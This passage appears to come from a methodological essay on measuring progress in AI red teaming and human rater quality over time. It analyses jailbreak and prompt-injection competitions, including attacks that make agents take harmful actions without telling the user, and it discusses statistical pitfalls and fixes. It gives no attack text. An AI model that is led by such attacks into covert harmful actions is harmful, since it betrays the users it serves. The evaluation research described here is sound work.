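| First round | 50% | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Last round, weaker team | 5% | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Last round, safer model | 50% | 0.825 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| Last round, some of each | 20% | 1.65 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

An elevenfold gap in skill is plausible. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks (general ways around a model's safety rules) about tenfold.

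The invented numbers show only that Meta's figure can't by itself establish that the model became safer. There are good reasons to think it did. Meta trained its models on data from the red-team exercises. It also compared two intermediate versions on the same test prompts, and the one trained with adversarial prompts scored higher for safety. But a change in the team could have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. If the later rounds had more skilled attackers, the model improved by more than the fourfold fall suggests.

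Meta could check for a weaker team by comparing the same people's rates across rounds. Even then, a fall in everyone's rate could mean people were tired or had run out of ideas. Red teaming is hard work. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people attacked a model for 45 minutes each and then filled in a workload questionnaire. They rated effort highest of its six parts, followed by mental demand, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. The study didn't test whether attackers became less successful as they tired, but a developer that runs much longer shifts should consider that possibility.

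### Trying old attacks on a new model

Meta also collected the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds and tested each new version on them. On average, the new versions rejected about 90% of the prompts. This figure doesn't depend on who is attacking now, because the prompts stay the same.

However, a test that reuses old prompts can't count new attacks. Suppose a team finds 200 successful prompts against the old model, and the new model rejects 180 of them. The same team then finds another 200 that work on the new model, at the same hourly rate. The developer can truthfully report that the new model rejects 90% of the old attacks, but it is as easy to break as the old one. This is a real risk when the developer trains the new model on those prompts, as Meta did with data from its exercises. Keeping a random subset of the prompts out of training would make the test more informative, although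 the new model could still fail against unfamiliar attacks.

The 90% also needs a baseline, because a successful prompt may fail the next time even if the model hasn't changed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without telling the user. They reran the attacks on several models, including the ones that each had originally fooled. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, so up to half failed even though the model hadn't changed. The rate was similar for several weaker models.

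This is regression to the mean among prompts instead of people. If 60% of Meta's prompts would have worked again on the old model, the retraining reduced their success rate from 60% to 10%, not from 100%. Meta's prompts and models were very different, so its true baseline could be higher or lower than 60%. A developer can measure its own baseline by rerunning the old prompts on the old model.

The old prompts also reflect who the earlier attackers were. If one attacker wrote 120 of the 200 prompts as variations on a single idea, a model that blocks that idea will reject at least 60% of the set. Counting the variations as one attack would keep that idea from dominating the result.

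### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's 2022 study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers, 307 from MTurk and 17 from the freelance marketplace Upwork. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, a concentration similar to that in other crowd work. They made roughly 620 attacks each, compared with 28 for each of the others. In an average over attacks, one of these prolific workers therefore counts as much as about 22 of the others.

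The crowdworkers attacked twelve versions of Anthropic's model, which combined three sizes with four levels of safety measures. Anthropic assigned the versions at random and didn't tell them which one they were attacking. Some versions wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful, and these were the hardest to break. Versions trained with RLHF became harder to break as they got larger, according to the reward model's scores, but the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

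Anthropic then checked whether differences between attackers could explain these results. It fitted a linear mixed model, in this case a regression with a separate baseline for each attacker, and controlled for how harmful each attacker's stated plan was and which platform they came from. Some attackers were much better than others at drawing out harmful answers, but the main results held after this adjustment.

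The check was worthwhile even with random assignment, because when about 50 people do most of the work, one version can easily get more than its share of the best attackers by chance. The order of the attacks could also matter. Anthropic built the safer versions partly with data from attacks on a simpler one, so at least some of those attacks must have come first. Separate baselines account for changes in who was attacking, but not for changes in how effective each person was. If people improved with practice, the later versions would have faced stronger attacks, and Anthropic's results would understate how much safer those versions were.

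### Comparing models and comparing periods

Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of attackers within a period, apart from chance differences, but the mix can still change from one period to the next.

Take the skilled and unskilled attackers from the Llama 2 example. Suppose the developer assigns them at random to model A, which they break at the rates given there, or to model B, which everyone breaks half as often:

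| | Skilled share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 50% | 1.8 per hour | 0.9 per hour |
| Period 2 | 5% | 0.45 per hour | 0.225 per hour |

Comparing A and B within either period correctly shows that B is twice as hard to break. But if the developer tests only B in period 1 and only A in period 2, A appears twice as hard to break.

The developer can avoid this by keeping an old model in every round and randomly assigning attackers to the old or the new model. Model A hasn't changed, so its fall from 1.8 to 0.45 must come from the attackers or the conditions. The developer can then judge B by comparing it with A in the same round. The main weakness is that attackers may already know how to break the old model, which would make the new one look better than it is.

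Even a fair comparison within one period applies only to that period's mix of attackers. Suppose B instead stops every unskilled attacker but has no effect on skilled ones. It would reduce the attack rate by 8% in period 1, from 1.8 to 1.65, and by 63% in period 2, from 0.45 to 0.165. A developer worried about expert attackers would greatly overestimate B's protection if they relied on the second team's results. Reporting results separately for skilled and unskilled attackers would show that B doesn't stop the skilled ones.

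The attackers' instructions may also change between periods. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much instructions matter with an AI attacker, which they could hold constant. They turned the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers into 45 versions and collected 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Whether a version had examples depended on which exercise it came from, so other differences between the exercises may explain part of this gap.

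Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the type of harm named in the instructions, so they had better evidence of its effect. A typical change in the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. They conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable. People may respond less strongly than an AI attacker, or differently, but a developer that rewrites its instructions between rounds shouldn't assume the effect is small.

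### Judging success

People often disagree about whether an attack worked. In Anthropic's study, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when Anthropic reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to at most 0.55 when it left out the attacker's ratings.

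When attackers judge their own attempts, changing the team also changes the judges. A new team that is just as skilled but more modest will report a lower success rate against the same model. Independent judges remove this problem, but the rate still depends on how they treat ambiguous attempts. The 20 people in *Dark and Bright Side* made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

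Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors affect the measured rate. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $h$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

$$\text{measured rate} = h\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, half the attacks on each of two models succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of the attacks on each model correctly. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks on the first model and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of the failed attacks, respectively, as successes.

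The same formula applies to one model judged at two different times. Suppose attacks really succeed 5% of the time and the judge recognises 90% of the successes. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 9.25%. If a stricter rule reduces these false alarms to 1%, the measured rate falls to 5.45%, although neither the model nor the attackers have changed. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, so the problem grows as models become safer. Rescoring old conversations under the new rule would reveal the effect of the rule change.

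Persistence also matters if the developer counts goals achieved instead of individual attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. A team that gives up sooner will achieve fewer of its goals, even if each attempt is just as likely to succeed.

### Red teaming in 2025 and 2026

Several recent exercises report how many people took part, but readers can infer little about the participants' skill from that number. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a safeguard system, mostly through an announcement on its website. It had a language model grade applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that a pilot exercise by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology enrolled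 457 people. Any adult living in the United States could enter its qualifying round. The two groups were about the same size, but they would probably have had quite different success rates against the same model.

Skill can also vary widely within one event. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, describe a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of participants solved the first challenge, and 34%, or about 74 people, solved the last. If only those 74 returned for another contest with an equally hard final challenge, the success rate on that challenge could be close to 100% even if the model hadn't changed.

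The best opportunity for a comparison over time might seem to be two competitions by the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long event in March and April 2025, and Dziemian and colleagues cover a later three-week one:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| AI models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
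| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The similar rates don't show that AI agents were equally easy to break in both competitions. The organisers used different models and scenarios, and in the later competition most attacks also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. The headline rates also don't separate returning attackers from new ones. The 2025 rate depends on the counting method too, as the paper gives an average of 12.7% when it counts successes per user session instead of per attempt.

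A few people also strongly influenced the later results. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The largest group of near-identical successes contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, and they worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If that person skips the next competition, its success rate could fall even if the models are no harder to attack.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios and the latest models each time. This will keep the test relevant but make a trend harder to interpret. Keeping a few old models and scenarios, and reporting how returning participants did on them, would help.

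The competition is more useful for comparing models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models to attack, but the organisers hid the models' names and made the default choice effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and the success rate. They take this as evidence that the differences came from the models, but the evidence is fairly weak because similar numbers of attackers could still include different numbers of experts.

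The reruns are stronger evidence because every model faced almost the same attacks, except for a few models that couldn't process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the hardest to break, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still far weaker, at 45%, but two other models did worse.

Timing can distort comparisons within a single competition. OpenAI's o3 was a late addition to the 2025 event, which may have inflated its attack rate, according to the paper. By then, participants had practised on other models, and those still competing may have been the keenest. In the later competition, GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves. Success rates against several other models rose temporarily partway through, possibly because someone found an effective approach and reused it.

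Assigning attackers to models makes comparisons cleaner. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 people each attacked ten combinations of a system and a task. The systems included GPT-5-Mini and a version retrained to resist such attacks. People succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the retrained version and 33 against the original. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, the extra attempts alone would have raised the success rate from 28% to 41%. The fall therefore can't come from attackers giving up sooner, although some of the difference in attempts may arise because people stop once they succeed. This is good evidence that retraining helped, but a later exercise with different attackers could not use 11.7% as its baseline.

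### A 40-fold increase in attack time

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase in expert effort at about 40 times. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a rise from minutes to several hours and calls it a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in safeguards.

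That wording attributes the whole increase to the models. If the institute used a slower expert for the newer model, part of the increase came from the attacker. A difference between professionals is very unlikely to explain most of a 40-fold increase, so the safeguards very probably did improve. The experts may also have become more skilled in the meantime, in which case the true improvement was even larger than measured.

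The direction of the change is much more certain than the exact multiple, which applies to two models and one kind of misuse. The institute says that safeguards vary hugely between providers and types of request. To measure the change more precisely, the institute could have several experts attack both models in the same month, with half starting on the older one.

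## Following the same raters over time

The simplest way to find out whether raters are improving is to compare each person's scores with their own earlier ones. A developer can choose a fixed cohort at the start and follow it even as the rest of the pool changes. In the pool described earlier, the overall average rose from 82.5% to 83.9%, but the average for the 80 raters who stayed fell 2 points, from 85.6% to 83.6%.

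### Three versions of the comparison

A developer that follows every rater present at the start learns what happened to the original pool. But this requires scores from raters who have since left, and few developers have those scores.

Analysts can keep only the raters who were present throughout, which economists call a balanced panel. This measures how feedback quality changed among the raters who stayed.

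The third version is a chain. The developer matches the raters in each adjacent pair of periods, averages their changes and adds up the results:

$$C_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i \in S_t} (q_{it} - q_{i,t-1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of $n_t$ raters who worked in both period $t$ and period $t-1$. Each link in the chain is the average change among these raters.

Here is the example pool over a full year, with every stayer still losing 2 points a quarter:

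| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 82.5% | 83.9% | 83.8% | 81.8% |
| 70 raters present throughout | 87.9% | 85.9% | 83.9% | 81.9% |
| Chained change since quarter 1 | – | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Raters matched with the previous quarter | – | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The pool average fell only 0.7 points over the year, but the balanced panel and the chain both show the 6-point fall. The table omits the first version because 30 of the original 100 raters left and have no later scores.

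The chain uses more raters than the balanced panel, including recent hires, and detects some declines that the panel misses. In the earlier example, half of the 80 raters lost 10 points and then quit. The panel shows no change because it includes only the 40 who stayed. The chain shows a fall of 5 points because it matched all 80 raters between the first two blocks.

However, a chain can drift away from any real level of quality. Suppose 50 of the 100 raters in a pool always score 80%. The other 50 each work for two quarters, scoring 78% in the first and 82% in the second, with 25 new ones starting every quarter. The pool average stays at 80%. But each link covers 50 raters who didn't change and 25 who gained 4 points, so the chain rises by 1.3 points a quarter, or more than 10 points in two years. This happens even though each link is correct and no rater ever improved by more than 4 points.

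### Wages in recessions

The best-known use of this method comes from economics. For decades, average real wages in the United States hardly seemed to respond to recessions. Shin and Solon (2006) write in *New Evidence on Real Wage Cyclicality within Employer-Employee Matches* that economists firmly believed this and developed several theories to explain it, including one in which employers insure their workers against pay cuts.

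An average wage can stay steady in a recession because low-paid workers lose the most hours. If 50 workers earn $30 an hour and 50 earn $10, the average is $20. If a recession then cuts everyone's pay by 5% and 10 of the low-paid workers lose their jobs, the average among those still working rises to $20.06, although every one of them took a pay cut.

Solon, Barsky and Parker avoided this in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages* (1994) by using a survey that returned to the same people each year. Unemployment rose from 5.6% in 1974 to 8.5% in 1975. Between those years, growth in the aggregate real wage rose by 0.9 percentage points, but their estimate of real wage growth among the same workers fell by 2.7 points. The two measures moved in opposite directions again in 1982, when unemployment rose by 2.1 points.

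Solon and colleagues followed the same men from 1967 to 1987 and found that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduced their real wage growth by about 1.4 points. Shin and Solon put the figure at 1.24 for men who stayed with the same employer, so the result doesn't depend on people changing jobs. The aggregate wage series gave only 0.6, compared with 1.16 for the same workers when Solon and colleagues combined men and women by their shares of earnings to make the comparison fairer. Following the same people therefore nearly doubled the estimated effect of a recession on pay. In the working-paper version, Solon, Barsky and Parker (1992) suggested that theories designed to explain why wages hardly responded might be unnecessary.

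*How Important Are Composition Effects for Aggregate Wage Growth?* (Cline, Rich and Tracy, 2026) disputes how much of the difference came from workers leaving. It used a different survey covering 1983 to 2022 and also found that the same workers' pay responded more strongly than the average wage, by 0.60 points against 0.36. But it attributes 95% of this gap to how the two measures weight people who kept working. Growth in an average wage depends mostly on high earners, while an average of individual growth rates gives everyone equal weight. The pay of the lowest quarter of earners was more than ten times as sensitive to unemployment as that of the highest quarter.

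Cline and colleagues' 95% depends on how they measure a recession. They use the difference between unemployment and its estimated normal level, and give good reasons for preferring it. When they instead used the yearly change in unemployment, as Solon and colleagues had, people joining, leaving or changing their hours accounted for the whole gap between average and individual pay changes. They also accept that these effects can be very strong when unemployment changes quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence that the average understates how far individuals' pay falls in a recession is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why it does.

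A developer can mistake a difference in weighting for an effect of turnover. Suppose nobody joins or leaves a pool of 100 raters. Twenty of them do 80% of the tasks and their scores don't change, while the other 80 each lose 5 points. The average per rater falls by 4 points, but the average per task falls by only 1, and the 3-point difference comes entirely from weighting. To measure how much turnover contributed, a developer must use the same weighting for the raters it follows as for the pool average.

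### When part of the cohort disappears

A fixed cohort has its own survivorship problem. Suppose 100 raters start at 85%. Half of them get tired of the work and fall to 75%, and four in five of those leave before the next test. The developer can then test only 60 people:

| | Raters | Score at the start | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady raters | 50 | 85% | 85% |
| Tired raters who stay | 10 | 85% | 75% |
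| Tired raters who leave | 40 | 85% | 75%, but not measured |
| Remaining cohort | 60 | 85% | 83.3% |
| Whole original cohort | 100 | 85% | 80% |

The remaining raters fell by 1.7 points, but the original cohort as a whole fell by 5. Chaining doesn't help here, because the 40 raters who left did so before anyone recorded their decline.

The developer could pay people to complete one last set of gold items when they leave. If it can't, it can work out how much the missing scores might matter. If the 40 leavers had stayed at 85%, the whole cohort would average 84%. If they had fallen to 50%, no better than guessing, it would average 70%. This range is too wide to be much use except to show how little the developer can conclude from the 83.3%. The developer can also give extra weight to remaining raters who resemble the ones who left, but this works only if they are also alike in whatever made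 people leave.

Losing this many people isn't unusual. *Longitudinal Loyalty* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024) surveys 300 crowd workers and reviews earlier research, citing studies that kept 80% of participants after a week and 56% over a year. If a developer kept 56% of its cohort every year, 100 raters would shrink to about 18 in three years. With 100 gold items per rater at each measurement, the standard error of the average change would grow from about 0.6 points to 1.3, so a real 2-point decline could easily look like chance.

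The raters who remain also become less relevant to the current pool. A cohort chosen in 2024 can't show whether people hired in 2026 are learning, especially if the developer has moved from generalists to specialists. Starting a new cohort every quarter and following each one for a year would keep the results up to date. Each person would also take part for less time, but even a year is a long commitment. Workers in the survey said they would commit to daily 15-minute sessions for an average of 21 days.

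### Practice and memorised answers

Testing people repeatedly can change how they perform. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. The average time per text on the repeated set fell from 6.56 minutes to 5.86. The average number of possible consequences listed per text rose from 2.28 to 3.27 among the psychologists and communication experts, while it barely changed among the parents, teachers and teenagers.

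The same people labelled the same texts, so neither turnover nor harder material can explain the change. But by the second time, they had spent a week with those 30 texts and attended a session after the first round to clear up misunderstandings. Markiewicz and colleagues had no answer key, so a longer list of consequences could reflect better judgment or just a habit of writing more. Mixing some new texts into the final round would have helped separate general skill from familiarity with the original 30.

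Familiarity with gold items can increase scores directly. A rater who gets 85% of unfamiliar items right and remembers the answers to a fifth of the gold set will score 88%. If raters share answers in a group chat, the whole cohort could appear to improve.

A developer can reduce this risk by preparing a large bank of items. With 400 items, each rater can answer 100 a quarter for a year, in a random order, without seeing any item twice. The difficulty stays the same on average because each quarter's items are a random sample of the same bank. Raters could still share answers with each other, so the developer should hold back some new items and compare scores on them at the end.

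Deliberate repeats are more useful when a task has no correct answer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied contrasting phrases in research papers. Two annotators each labelled items in random order, including 80 hidden repeats, and gave the same label again in 61 and 67 cases. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. An average can therefore nearly double even when the same person is doing the same task.

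### Learning, fatigue and working conditions

A developer who finds that the same raters' scores changed still has to find out why. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label Setswana tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The same three labelled every tweet. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

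Fatigue is one possible explanation for the drop in agreement. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which could mean they were paying less attention. All the students also worked faster over time, but most of the speed-up came before agreement dropped. Agreement barely varied with tweet length, though this is a weak test of whether later tweets were harder to judge.

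The strongest pattern involved timing. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. In later batches, the students spread their work out more, apparently because of tests and deadlines. Abdulmumin and colleagues treat simultaneous work as a predictor of quality. But the near-perfect agreement could also mean the students were sitting together and discussing the tweets, even though the software hid their labels from each other. If so, agreement fell partly because they started working independently, and the later labels might be better evidence of what each student thought.

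A developer can separate some of these causes by changing the conditions. If scores recover after a week off, fatigue is a likely cause of the earlier decline, since raters should keep most of their skills over the break. The developer should randomly choose who takes the break, because otherwise the most tired people may volunteer. A new deadline or pay rule will tend to affect new and experienced raters at the same time.

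Steady scores can also hide these effects. Hata and colleagues found that long-serving crowd workers' accuracy barely changed, but learning could have raised their accuracy about as much as boredom lowered it.

### A year with two groups of annotators

In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of annotators over about a year at IBM. The annotators wrote conversations with a chatbot that looks up documents before answering, and corrected its answers. The 7 internal annotators could message the researchers directly and were paid by the hour. The 40 external annotators heard from the researchers only through a vendor, which paid for each accepted conversation.

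After a pilot, the researchers asked both groups for harder conversations, improved the instructions and added hints to the software. The averages changed as follows:

| | Internal, pilot | Internal, main task | External, pilot | External, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Turns with a corrected answer | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

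In the review that followed, 87% of the internal group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the external group's. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer feedback produces better but fewer conversations.

The figures fit that conclusion but can't isolate the effect of feedback. Hourly pay encourages people to take their time, while payment per conversation encourages speed. The internal annotators were also more experienced, and they reviewed the work, including their own group's. The comparison may even make the external group look better than it was, because the vendor rejected 309 of that group's 800 conversations before the researchers calculated the averages for the main task.

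Much of the internal group's lead also comes from writing longer conversations. The share of turns with a corrected answer rose by fairly similar amounts in the two groups, from about 41% to 92% in the internal group and from 28% to 71% in the external group.

The study reports group averages and doesn't follow individuals from the pilot to the main task. The external average could have risen because annotators learned, because the weaker ones wrote fewer conversations, or because the vendor filtered out bad work. Matching each annotator's pilot conversations with their later ones, and weighting every annotator equally, would rule out the second explanation. Including the rejected conversations would rule out the third.

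### Changes in the rater's state

Working conditions might also change what raters prefer, not just how accurate they are. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* defines a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control while rating. Its main prediction is that raters who see a lot of distressing material will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support.

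If a share $f$ of labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance that they choose a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall preference for that answer shifts by

$$f\delta$$

With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. It may not improve precision much either, because people who share a vendor and a schedule may change together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they give only as much information as about 48 independent raters:

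$$\frac{1000}{1 + (200-1) \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

The numbers are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from raters. The evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, which can be far more disturbing than comparing chatbot answers. The paper also proposes a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of the open model Tulu 3 to test whether its measures can detect the predicted style of answer. The pilot couldn't show that the raters' state had caused that style.

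Companies could test the idea properly with their own records if they followed each rater's choices on comparable prompts and logged their hours, breaks and recent exposure to distressing content. Agreement rates might not show the problem at all, because raters who all shift in the same direction may still agree with each other.

### Tenure, joining date and calendar time

Even complete records can't fully separate three possible influences on a rater's score. Tenure is how long the person has worked, and it matters if people learn or get tired. Joining date matters if the developer recruits better or worse people over time. Calendar time matters if the tasks or the scoring change for everyone. But any two of these determine the third:

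$$\text{calendar time} = \text{joining date} + \text{tenure}$$

Suppose raters who join in three successive quarters score as follows:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in quarter 1 | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Joined in quarter 2 | – | 80% | 82% |
| Joined in quarter 3 | – | – | 80% |

Several explanations would produce this table. The most obvious is that raters gain 2 points with each quarter of experience. Another is that nobody learned anything, the tasks became 2 points easier each quarter, and each new group of recruits was 2 points weaker than the last. A third is that raters gained 5 points a quarter from experience, while the tasks became 3 points harder each quarter and each new group was 3 points stronger than the last.

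The developer has more reason to keep experienced raters if the first of these explanations is right, and to improve recruiting if the second is. If the third is right, the tasks are getting harder quickly, which matters a great deal to a developer that wants to know whether people can still supervise its models.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the change in score per quarter of tenure, joining date and calendar time, respectively. Adding any number $k$ to $a$ and $b$ and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every predicted score the same. More raters or a longer study won't help separate these three effects, because the problem isn't caused by noise.

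Following the same people removes joining date from the comparison, since a person's joining date never changes. Any remaining change combines the effects of tenure and calendar time. For example, the Reddit users' comments became longer after they joined, but their tenure and the site's age were increasing together. Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If every group's scores drop by 5 points in the same quarter, experience is an unlikely explanation, since the groups have different amounts of it.

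The developer needs information from outside the table to separate steady trends. Drawing gold items at random from one fixed bank and keeping the answer key unchanged removes the two most obvious calendar effects, but changes in pay or workload could still affect all raters.

A better solution is to randomise when people start. The developer could recruit 100 people at once and randomly choose 50 to begin immediately and 50 to begin a quarter later. The two halves should be equally able on average, so if they take the same test in the second quarter, any difference beyond chance comes from the first half's extra experience. With 100 gold items each and the spread of scores in the earlier gold-item example, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the developer could detect a large gain but not a small one. The developer would also have to test the people who quit during the first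 quarter, because the second half would still include people who would go on to quit.

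## Adjusting for who is in the pool

A developer can follow the same raters only while enough of them stay. When it looks back over three years of records, it may find that hardly anyone worked throughout. It can still estimate the trend by adjusting each period's scores for who was present and what they worked on. But every adjustment relies on an assumption about the missing raters, and the developer often can't check that assumption against the remaining records.

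### Standardisation

Standardisation recalculates each period's average as if the mix of raters and tasks had never changed. The developer sorts its records into cells, such as experts on hard items or generalists on easy ones, and gives each cell the same weight in every period:

$$Q_t^{\text{std}} = \sum_k W_k\, q_{kt}, \qquad \sum_k W_k = 1$$

Here $q_{kt}$ is the average score in cell $k$ in period $t$, and $W_k$ is that cell's fixed weight. Like Kitagawa's method, standardisation needs only group averages, and with either method, turnover within a group can look like a change in individual raters.

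In an earlier example, raters improved by 3 points on both easy and hard items, but the average fell from 84% to 78% because easy items shrank from 80% of the work to 50%. With easy items fixed at 80%, the second quarter's average is 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 63 = 87%, which is 3 points higher than the first quarter's.

The choice of mix matters when cells change by different amounts. In the example where coders' scores fell from 84% to 80% and writers' rose from 80% to 84%, the standardised average rises by 2.4 points if coders have a fixed weight of 20%, doesn't change if their weight is 50%, and falls by 2.4 points if it is 80%. Each result is correct for its own mix. The developer should choose the mix before seeing the scores, and publish the cell averages too.

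Standardisation assumes that the people in a cell are comparable from one period to the next, and retiering can badly violate that assumption. When the developer demoted its weakest expert in the five-rater example, both tier averages rose and the pool average correctly stayed at 86.4%. Standardising to the old mix of three experts and two standard raters gives 89.9%, a false gain of 3.5 points. The developer therefore has to apply one set of tier definitions to every period before standardising.

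Small cells also make the result unreliable. If only 50 hard items remain in a quarter, chance typically moves their average by about 7 points. With a fixed weight of 20%, that cell then moves the standardised average by about 1.4 points. If no hard items remain, the developer has no average to weight for that cell.

### Counting raters for those who left

Inverse-probability weighting gives each remaining rater extra weight to stand in for similar raters who left. *Missing data approaches for probability regression models with missing outcomes with applications* traces it to surveys, where statisticians used it to standardise results to a different population from the one they had sampled. Here, that population is the original cohort. If $p_i$ is the estimated probability that a rater like $i$ would still be present, the weighted average over the remaining raters is

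$$\hat{Q} = \frac{\sum_i q_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

*Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* introduces the idea with six people, two of whose ages are missing. Students look for people who resemble those two, and match one woman who has graduated with another. If half of the women who have graduated have a recorded age, each woman with a recorded age counts twice.

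In the drop-out example, 50 raters stayed at 85% and 50 fell to 75%, but only 10 of the second group remained, so the average of those still working was 83.3%. The steady raters all stayed and count once. One in five of the decliners stayed, so each counts five times:

$$\frac{50 \times 85 + 10 \times 5 \times 75}{50 + 10 \times 5} = 80$$

This is the true average of the original cohort.

To do this, the developer must have recorded something that distinguishes the two groups, such as a drop in the tired raters' hours before they left. Starting scores won't help, because everyone began at 85%. Without a distinguishing record, the developer has to assign all 100 raters the same 60% chance of remaining. Every remaining rater then gets the same weight, and the average stays at 83.3%.

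The method also fails if leavers' scores differ from those of stayers with the same recorded characteristics. If the 40 tired raters who left had fallen to 65% instead of 75%, the true average would be 76%, but the weighted average would still be 80%. *Analysis of Incomplete Data Using Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators* states that, to estimate a mean, the recorded characteristics must explain whose scores are missing. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* adds that the model used to calculate the weights must be correct. The remaining raters' scores can't show whether leaving depended on something unrecorded, so giving leavers a final test is more useful than building a more elaborate model.

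Large weights also reduce precision. In the example, the 60 remaining raters give only about as much information as 33 equally weighted ones, because half the result depends on 10 of them. If all the tired raters had left, there would be no one whose ratings could be weighted to represent them.

Weighting may gain a developer a lot when estimating the cohort's average, but little when comparing trained and untrained raters. *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies* (Metten, Costet and colleagues, 2022) used simulations to test weighting on estimates of how strongly one variable affects another. Across nine patterns of drop-out, with about 40% of people missing, weighting was no less biased than ignoring the people who left and was always less precise. When leaving depended only on recorded variables, ignoring the leavers caused no bias in these estimates, so weighting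 had nothing to correct.

Even then, weighting may change little in practice. Lee, Matheson and colleagues (2026) tested 108 patients and 85 comparison participants in *Cognitive Trajectories over 13 Years in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*. Only 51% of the patients returned for any follow-up, and those who didn't had scored lower on most tests at the start. With or without weights, the patients' scores changed no differently from the comparison group's. This suggests that the differences recorded at the start didn't distort the result, but neither analysis could detect a later decline that made patients drop out.

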